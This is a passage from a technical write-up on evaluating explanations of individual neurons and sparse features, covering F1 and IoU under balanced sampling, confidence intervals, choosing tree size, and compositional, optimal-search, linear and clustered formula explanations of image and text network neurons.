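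If the validation sets were balanced, many of Zhang's scores would be lower at the natural firing rate, but we can't tell how much lower from F1 alone. For a feature that fires on 1% of inputs, a balanced F1 of 0.99 could mean a natural F1 of 0.99 if all the errors are misses, or 0.50 if they are all false alarms. The drop would also depend on the layer. The table's rates of 1.3% and 7.2% are the averages for transcoder layers 1 and 5, and the same error rates could give an F1 of 0.72 in layer 1 and 0.93 in layer 5. Exact rules, such as "square 27 is still empty", would keep their scores.

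Giving each non-firing example more weight can correct a score from a balanced sample. Suppose a tree makes 10 misses on 1,000 firing examples and 10 false alarms on 1,000 non-firing ones. If the feature fires on 1% of inputs, each non-firing example counts 99 times, so the 10 false alarms become 990 and F1 is 0.66. But this estimate rests on only 10 false alarms, so the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, which puts F1 between 0.52 and 0.80. A larger sample of non-firing inputs would narrow this range.

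### Sanity checks for balanced scores

Oikarinen and colleagues provide a framework for comparing such choices. They treat every evaluation as a comparison of two lists, one giving the neuron's activation on each input and the other recording where the explanation applies. For a tree, the second list contains its predictions. Evaluations can differ in the metric, the source of the second list, the inputs, and whether they score whole inputs or smaller parts such as words and pixels.

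One of their sanity checks adds wrong labels to a correct explanation until the explanation applies to twice as many inputs. F1 passes this check, but balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on firing and non-firing inputs, fails. The first two columns of results below are theirs, for a neuron that the original explanation describes perfectly. The last column shows the same check for F1 on a balanced sample, calculated with the formula above.

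| Firing rate | Fall in F1 | Fall in balanced accuracy | Fall in F1 on a balanced sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.333 | 0.056 | 0.053 |
| 1% | 0.333 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.1% | 0.333 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

Balancing the test set makes F1 behave like balanced accuracy for rare features. At a firing rate of 1%, an explanation can be wrong half the time it predicts firing and still score 0.995.

Tests on real neurons in vision and language models gave similar results for balanced accuracy. Adding the wrong labels lowered F1 noticeably for 99.8% of neurons, but balanced accuracy for only 54%. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested correlation on a sample in which half the inputs were among those that activated the neuron most strongly. Correlation fell for only 60% of neurons with this sample, compared with 99.9% with ordinary sampling. They say oversampling strong activations is acceptable if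 the score corrects for it.

F1 passes the checks, but correlation did better in another test. Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons with known concepts and measured how well each metric ranked correct explanations above wrong ones. Correlation scored 0.877, F1 0.814 and balanced accuracy 0.798, where 1 is perfect. The researchers suggest that metrics using the full activation do better because thresholding discards information.

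### Features with very few firings

Zhang's minimum of three firing and three non-firing examples per feature is too low to rule out coincidence. If a descriptor is true half the time and is unrelated to the feature, it separates three firing from three non-firing examples perfectly with probability 2 × (1/2)^6, or 1 in 32. Among 700 such descriptors, about 22 would do so by chance. With ten examples of each kind, the expected number would be about 0.001. Real descriptors overlap and are rarely true exactly half the time, so these numbers are rough estimates.

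Testing on held-out examples exposes some of these coincidences, but one or two examples are too few. An unrelated descriptor would classify one firing and one non-firing example correctly a quarter of the time, giving it a validation F1 of 1. Zhang doesn't report how many features were close to the minimum.

Correct predictions on non-firing inputs don't enter F1, so adding more of them does little to make the score more reliable. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, give error bounds that make this explicit. With 95% confidence, the error in a measured proportion is at most

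√(ln 40 / (2n))

n is the number of test inputs for accuracy, but only the number of firings for recall. If a feature fires on 100 of 10,000 inputs, the bound is 0.014 for accuracy and 0.14 for recall. Comparing several explanations on the same data loosens the bound. With ten candidate trees, the 40 in the bound becomes 400, and the bound for recall rises to 0.17.

Intersection over union (IoU) can be used to get a narrower interval for F1. IoU is a simple proportion, so standard methods such as Wilson's give an interval for it, and the formula that links IoU to F1 converts both ends. For example, 80 true positives, 20 false positives and 20 false negatives give an IoU of 80/120 and an F1 of 0.80, with a 95% Wilson interval for F1 of 0.73 to 0.85. In the simulations of *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (2023), Wilson intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time even at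 the smallest sample size, 25, while the more common Wald intervals sometimes contained it only 90% of the time.

The bootstrap, which recalculates F1 on many random resamples of the test data, is easier to apply to complicated data but can understate the uncertainty. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on a class that makes up 10% of inputs. With 30 to 100 inputs, its 95% intervals rarely contained the true F1 even 90% of the time. Adding a small constant to the counts raised that rate.

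### Choosing a leaf limit

These results suggest the following procedure for a single neuron or sparse feature.

1. Divide the data into three parts, one for fitting trees, one for choosing their size and one for the final score. Keep all positions from a game in the same part, because they resemble each other.
2. Use the natural firing rate in the second and third parts. Balanced data is fine for fitting, but the leaf labels should then be reset using natural rates. This is cheap in Othello, where a program computes the descriptors. When people have to label the inputs, methods like those in *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) can help choose a small subset that still gives a good estimate for the whole dataset.
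3. Fit trees with every number of leaves from one to about sixteen, and a few larger ones. Don't stop the first time F1 fails to rise, since the next split may depend on the one that seemed useless.
4. Fit a random forest to the same data and descriptors, and score it on the same inputs.
5. Choose the smallest tree whose F1 is within a fixed margin, such as 0.02, of the best tree's. To see how certain the difference is, resample whole games and score both trees on each resample.
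6. Score the chosen tree once on the third part, and report the interval with the score. Then refit it on resampled training data. Yan and colleagues use a similar method to find a set of plausible explanations for each neuron. If the simplified formula keeps changing, the data doesn't single out one rule.

For example, an invented neuron that fires on 5% of inputs might give these results:

| Model | F1 |
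|---|---|
| 1 leaf, always "fires" | 0.10 |
| 2 leaves | 0.58 |
| 3 leaves | 0.58 |
| 4 leaves | 0.83 |
| 8 leaves | 0.84 |
| 16 leaves | 0.84 |
| Random forest | 0.85 |

With a margin of 0.02, the procedure picks a tree with four leaves. If the forest had scored 0.96, the next step would be to try a better search or a larger tree, because the descriptors would contain information that the small trees don't use.

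With the forest at 0.85, the neuron's activations on the tree's errors are a better guide to the cause. If most missed firings are just above the threshold and most false alarms just below it, the cause is probably threshold noise, and moving the threshold may help more than adding leaves. If the tree misses many strong activations, those inputs are the best place to look for a missing descriptor or a pair of descriptors that matter only in combination.

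## Logical formulas for neurons that process images and text

Researchers can make the list of descriptors for Othello as long as they like, because a program can compute any fact about the board. For photographs and sentences, they have to rely on the labels a dataset provides. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, used such labels to explain neurons by searching directly for a formula that joins labelled concepts with AND, OR and NOT, instead of fitting trees. Their method extends Network Dissection, in which Bau and colleagues gave each neuron the single concept that matched it best.

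### Searching for a formula

For images, Mu and Andreas used a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs by scene, such as "corridor" or "swimming hole". It is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image and outputs a grid of activations instead of one number. They studied the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer and described them using 1,105 concepts with pixel-level labels, covering scenes, objects, parts of objects and colours. *CoSy* (2024) notes that the need for pixel-level labels limits where the method can be used.

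The search for one neuron has four steps.

1. Enlarge the grid of activations to the size of the image. The neuron fires at a pixel if its activation there is in its top 0.5% over the whole dataset.
2. Score each concept by IoU, comparing the pixels where the neuron fires with the pixels that have the label. Keep the ten best concepts.
3. Combine each of the ten with every concept, using AND, OR and AND NOT. This gives about 33,000 new formulas. Score them all and keep the ten best.
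4. Repeat step 3 until the formulas reach the length limit, which counts concepts, and return the best one.

This procedure is a beam search with a beam size of ten. Trying every formula would take far too long, since there are about 12 billion with just three concepts.

The text network takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). This task is called natural-language inference. Mu and Andreas explained neurons in the network's last hidden layer. Each neuron outputs one number per sentence pair and counts as firing when that number is above zero. The descriptors record which of 2,000 common words and which parts of speech appear in each sentence, and how many words the two sentences share.

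### An image neuron and a text neuron

The best one-concept explanation of image unit 106 is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The best formula with ten concepts has an IoU of 0.17. It lists eight places, including bullrings, tennis courts and baseball fields, and excludes football fields and railings. A person would probably summarise it as "sports grounds, but not football fields". The search can't produce that summary because "sports ground" isn't among its concepts.

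A simple neuron can also get a strange formula if the dataset doesn't label the concept it detects. For example, Mu and Andreas think a neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails, which have no label. They inspected 128 image neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% fired for at least some unrelated ones.

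Text unit 870 has this formula:

((((NOT hypothesis: man) AND premise: man) OR hypothesis: eating) AND NOT premise: woman) OR hypothesis: dancing

The formula's main condition is that "man" appears in the premise but not in the hypothesis. When the neuron fires, it pushes the network towards "contradiction". This is a shortcut, since a change from a man to a woman often means a contradiction in the training data, but not always.

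The formula is also too literal. One pair that strongly activates the neuron has "a guy" in the premise and "a woman" in the hypothesis. The formula misses this pair because it includes "man" but not "guy", although the neuron seems to respond to both. Mu and Andreas's search can replace a word with a group of similar words, but it didn't do so here.

### How length compares with leaves

The average IoU of the image neurons rises from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, an increase of 68%, and gains little after that. For the text neurons, it is still rising at 30 concepts. We can compare these scores with those of the trees by converting them to F1, using F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

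| What the formula explains | Concepts | Leaves in the matching tree | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image neurons, average IoU | 1 | 2 | 0.059 | 0.11 |
| Image neurons, average IoU | 10 | 11 | 0.099 | 0.18 |
| Image unit 106 | 1 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Image unit 106 | 3 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Image unit 106 | 10 | 11 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Text unit 870 | 5 | 6 | 0.123 | 0.22 |
| Text unit 39 ("nobody" in the hypothesis) | 4 | 5 | 0.465 | 0.63 |

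The leaf counts follow from the way the search always attaches a new concept, C, to the whole of an existing formula, X. "X OR C" means "fires if C is true, otherwise check X". "X AND NOT C" means "does not fire if C is true, otherwise check X". Each concept becomes one test with a leaf on one side, and the last concept added comes first in the tree. A formula with N different concepts becomes a chain with N tests and N + 1 leaves.

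A limit of three concepts is therefore slightly stricter than a limit of four leaves. Four leaves also allow balanced trees, such as "if C then A, otherwise B", which formulas built this way can't express at any length. These formulas also can't express "both A and B, or both C and D".

Image neurons score much lower than most of the Othello units, partly because the comparison is strict. If a neuron detects pool tables perfectly but fires only on the middle tenth of each table, the formula "pool table" has an IoU of 0.1, even though it names the right object. The baseline is also very low, since a formula that is true everywhere has an IoU of only 0.005 for these neurons.

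The baseline IoU can be high for text neurons. The formula for unit 473 has an IoU of 0.586, but it requires little more than that the premise contain a noun and the hypothesis not contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". Most sentence pairs meet these conditions, so the IoU may be high mostly because the neuron fires often. Mu and Andreas call the neuron's function "unclear".

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco warn in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially. A search over more formulas is more likely to find one that fits chance patterns in the data, and Mu and Andreas apparently scored their formulas on the same data they used for the search. The risk is greater for text, where they used only 10,000 sentence pairs and more than 4,000 descriptors.

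Still, a few extra concepts help tell neurons apart. When each label uses one concept, 15 image neurons share the label "pool table", and only 42% of the labels belong to a single neuron. That share rises to 97% with three concepts.

### Beam search, greedy splitting and optimal search

Greedy splitting keeps one tree, while beam search keeps several candidate formulas. The first invented neuron, which roughly follows "C, or both A and B", illustrates why beam search isn't always better.

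A greedy tree finds this rule with four leaves. Beam search has to build it as "(A AND B) OR C", so "A AND B" must still be in the beam after the second step. But "A AND B" has an IoU of only 0.37, compared with 0.75 for "C OR A". A beam of one keeps "C OR A", which no third concept improves. A beam of ten is enough if A, B and C are the only descriptors. If we add eight irrelevant descriptors that are each true half the time, "C OR D" has an IoU of 0.63 for each irrelevant descriptor D, and these formulas push "A AND B" out of the beam.

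The greedy tree ignores the irrelevant descriptors because it can add A and B below C, where they matter. A split that prepares for later ones can also lower impurity, whereas beam search ranks unfinished formulas by their current IoU.

In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) developed a search that always finds the best formula, so that they could measure how often beam search misses it. For each unfinished formula, their algorithm calculates an upper bound on the IoU that any extension could reach. For example, the number of firing pixels that "X OR C" covers can't exceed the number X covers plus the number C covers. It drops a formula if its upper bound is below a score that another formula is already certain to reach.

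They compared this search with beam search on three image networks, using formulas of up to three concepts:

| Network | Neurons for which beam search missed the best formula | Average IoU for those neurons, beam search | Average IoU for those neurons, optimal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The gains are too small for poor searching to be the main reason for the low scores, at least among formulas of this kind. "Optimal" here means the best among formulas that add different concepts one at a time, so a balanced tree might still score higher.

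Even so, the optimal search can change what a person concludes about a neuron. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". Both have the same IoU because no image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room. The first formula implies that the neuron would not activate for a ball pit in a dining room, but that claim can't be tested with this dataset.

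The optimal search took about 96 minutes per neuron on a dataset with 1,198 overlapping concepts, slightly less than ordinary beam search. Beam search sped up with the same bounds took about two minutes. La Rosa and Gilpin tested only convolutional networks and left transformers for future work. They expect the optimal search to be slower on text data like Mu and Andreas's, where nearly every input has several labels and the bounds are looser.

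### Editing inputs to test a formula

A correct formula should predict what happens when the input changes. Mu and Andreas tested this with "copy-paste" examples. They studied neurons that feed directly into the final scores, so a neuron's output weights show which answer it supports. They picked a neuron that strongly supports some answer, edited an input to make the neuron's formula true or false, and checked whether the network's answer changed.

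One neuron that supports "swimming hole" has a formula for water that isn't blue. Making the water in a photograph blue changed the prediction from "swimming hole" to "grotto". Another neuron supports "clean room" but also detects ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into an image of a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room".

In the text network, unit 39 fires when the hypothesis contains "nobody", and it makes the network more likely to answer "contradiction". For the premise "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen", the network correctly answered that "The ladies are cooking" follows. Mu and Andreas then changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The correct answer became "neutral", since someone else might be cooking too, but the network answered "contradiction".

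These edits test more than IoU does, because they use the formula to predict new behaviour. But an edit also changes the activations of many other neurons. The blue-water edit worked on several other networks trained on the same photographs, so it may reflect a bias in the training data that affects many neurons. The igloo edit worked only on the network Mu and Andreas had analysed, which makes it better evidence about that network's igloo neuron. One could isolate the neuron's effect by running the edited image with the neuron held at its original activation and checking whether the prediction changes back.

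Some of the text examples are weaker evidence because the network's answer stays the same. In one, Mu and Andreas removed part of the premise so that the correct answer changed from "contradiction" to "neutral". The network still answered "contradiction", as the formula for unit 15 predicts, but a network that ignored the removed words would do the same. Mu and Andreas present selected examples instead of an overall success rate, and they warn against treating the formulas as causal proof.

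They also compared each neuron's IoU with the network's accuracy on inputs where that neuron fires. The correlation was 0.31 for images but −0.60 for text. Most text descriptors are single words, so a text neuron with an accurate formula usually follows a shortcut like the one for "nobody". A high IoU therefore doesn't mean the neuron helps the network reason correctly.

### Activations below the threshold

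The image formulas describe only the top 0.5% of each neuron's activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) argue in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that this leaves out most of what a neuron does. One neuron in ResNet-50, another image classifier, activates most strongly for snowmobiles, skis and sleds, and less strongly for dog-like animals. A formula fitted only to the highest activations would miss the animals.

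To measure how much the lower activations matter, they set each neuron to zero and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. They then ranked the images by the neuron's activation and added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the highest activation.

| Images included, strongest activations first | Share of the neuron's total effect, all layers | Share in the last group of layers |
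|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

Their alternative, a linear explanation, predicts the activation itself as a weighted sum of concepts. The explanation for the snow-and-dogs neuron begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, where each word stands for the probability that the image shows that thing. The probabilities come from existing labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase fits an image. The algorithm adds at most ten concepts, and adds each one only if it raises the correlation between predicted and real activations on validation images by more than 0.02.

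For ResNet-50, linear explanations based on SigLIP use 4.7 concepts on average, and their predictions have an average correlation of 0.38 with the activations on test images, compared with 0.12 for Network Dissection's single concepts. Part of the gain comes from scoring the explanations with a related SigLIP model. With a less closely related model, the scores fell to 0.30 and 0.10. Oikarinen and Weng didn't include Mu and Andreas's formulas, so the comparisons don't show how much of the gain comes from using weights instead of logic.

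A correlation of 0.38 also leaves most of the variation unexplained, and the predictions do even worse as substitutes for the neurons. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced neurons with their predicted activations, the average score was 0.073, on a scale where using the mean activation scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1. They note that Bills and colleagues ran such a test on language models in 2023 and found that most explanations written by GPT-4 scored close to zero.

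Like lasso, linear explanations can't require several facts to hold at once. For the neuron that detects non-blue water, a weighted sum would give "water" a positive weight and "blue" a negative one. It would then predict a lower activation for blue sky than for grass, although neither contains water, so the neuron shouldn't respond to either.

### One formula for each range

La Rosa and colleagues also used logical formulas but fitted several per neuron. They used a clustering algorithm to divide each neuron's positive activations into five ranges, then searched for a three-concept formula for each range. The table gives their averages for the last layer of ResNet-18, with their measures renamed precision and recall. An "unspecialised" formula, such as "black OR blue OR grey", is one that the search also returns for untrained networks.

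| Activation range | IoU | Precision | Recall | Unspecialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0% |

The least meaningful formulas have the highest IoU. The lowest range and a formula that lists common colours probably each cover a large part of most images, so they overlap by chance. If the range covered 34% of all pixels and an unrelated formula covered 54%, the IoU would be 0.26, almost the same as the real score. Running the search on an untrained network is therefore a useful check on any formula with a high IoU.

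The upper ranges often add information. One neuron responds to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. Another responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85% of neurons fire for unrelated concepts over all five ranges, compared with Mu and Andreas's 31% for the top range alone. La Rosa and colleagues stress that such judgements are subjective.

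### What can be said for a single threshold

One argument for a single high threshold is that the strongest activations have a disproportionate effect. In Oikarinen and Weng's results, the top 2% of images account for about five times their proportional share of the effect. Their percentages also refer to whole images, while Mu and Andreas's threshold is a percentage of pixels. If a neuron fires on a tenth of the area of each image where it fires at all, the top 0.5% of pixels is spread over 5% of the images.

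Oikarinen and Weng's measurement of the effect may also exaggerate the role of weak activations. They added up absolute changes, so many tiny effects in opposite directions can add up to a large total. They also set neurons to zero, so part of the effect may come from removing a constant. Replacing each neuron's activation with its mean would show how much of the effect depends on differences between images.

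A single formula is also easier to read. Five formulas of three concepts each give a person 15 concepts to combine, which Oikarinen and Weng consider too complicated. A high threshold ignores the lowest range of activations, but that range is almost always unspecialised.

These replies justify leaving out the weakest activations, but not the middle ones. Ranges 3 and 4 almost never have the default formulas of an untrained network, and a threshold at the top 0.5% excludes most of the activations in those ranges. Fitting a formula or a small tree at two or three thresholds is a compromise that takes little extra compute. One threshold is enough for a neuron if the rule stays the same, but if it changes, for example from snow to dogs, the reader needs both rules.
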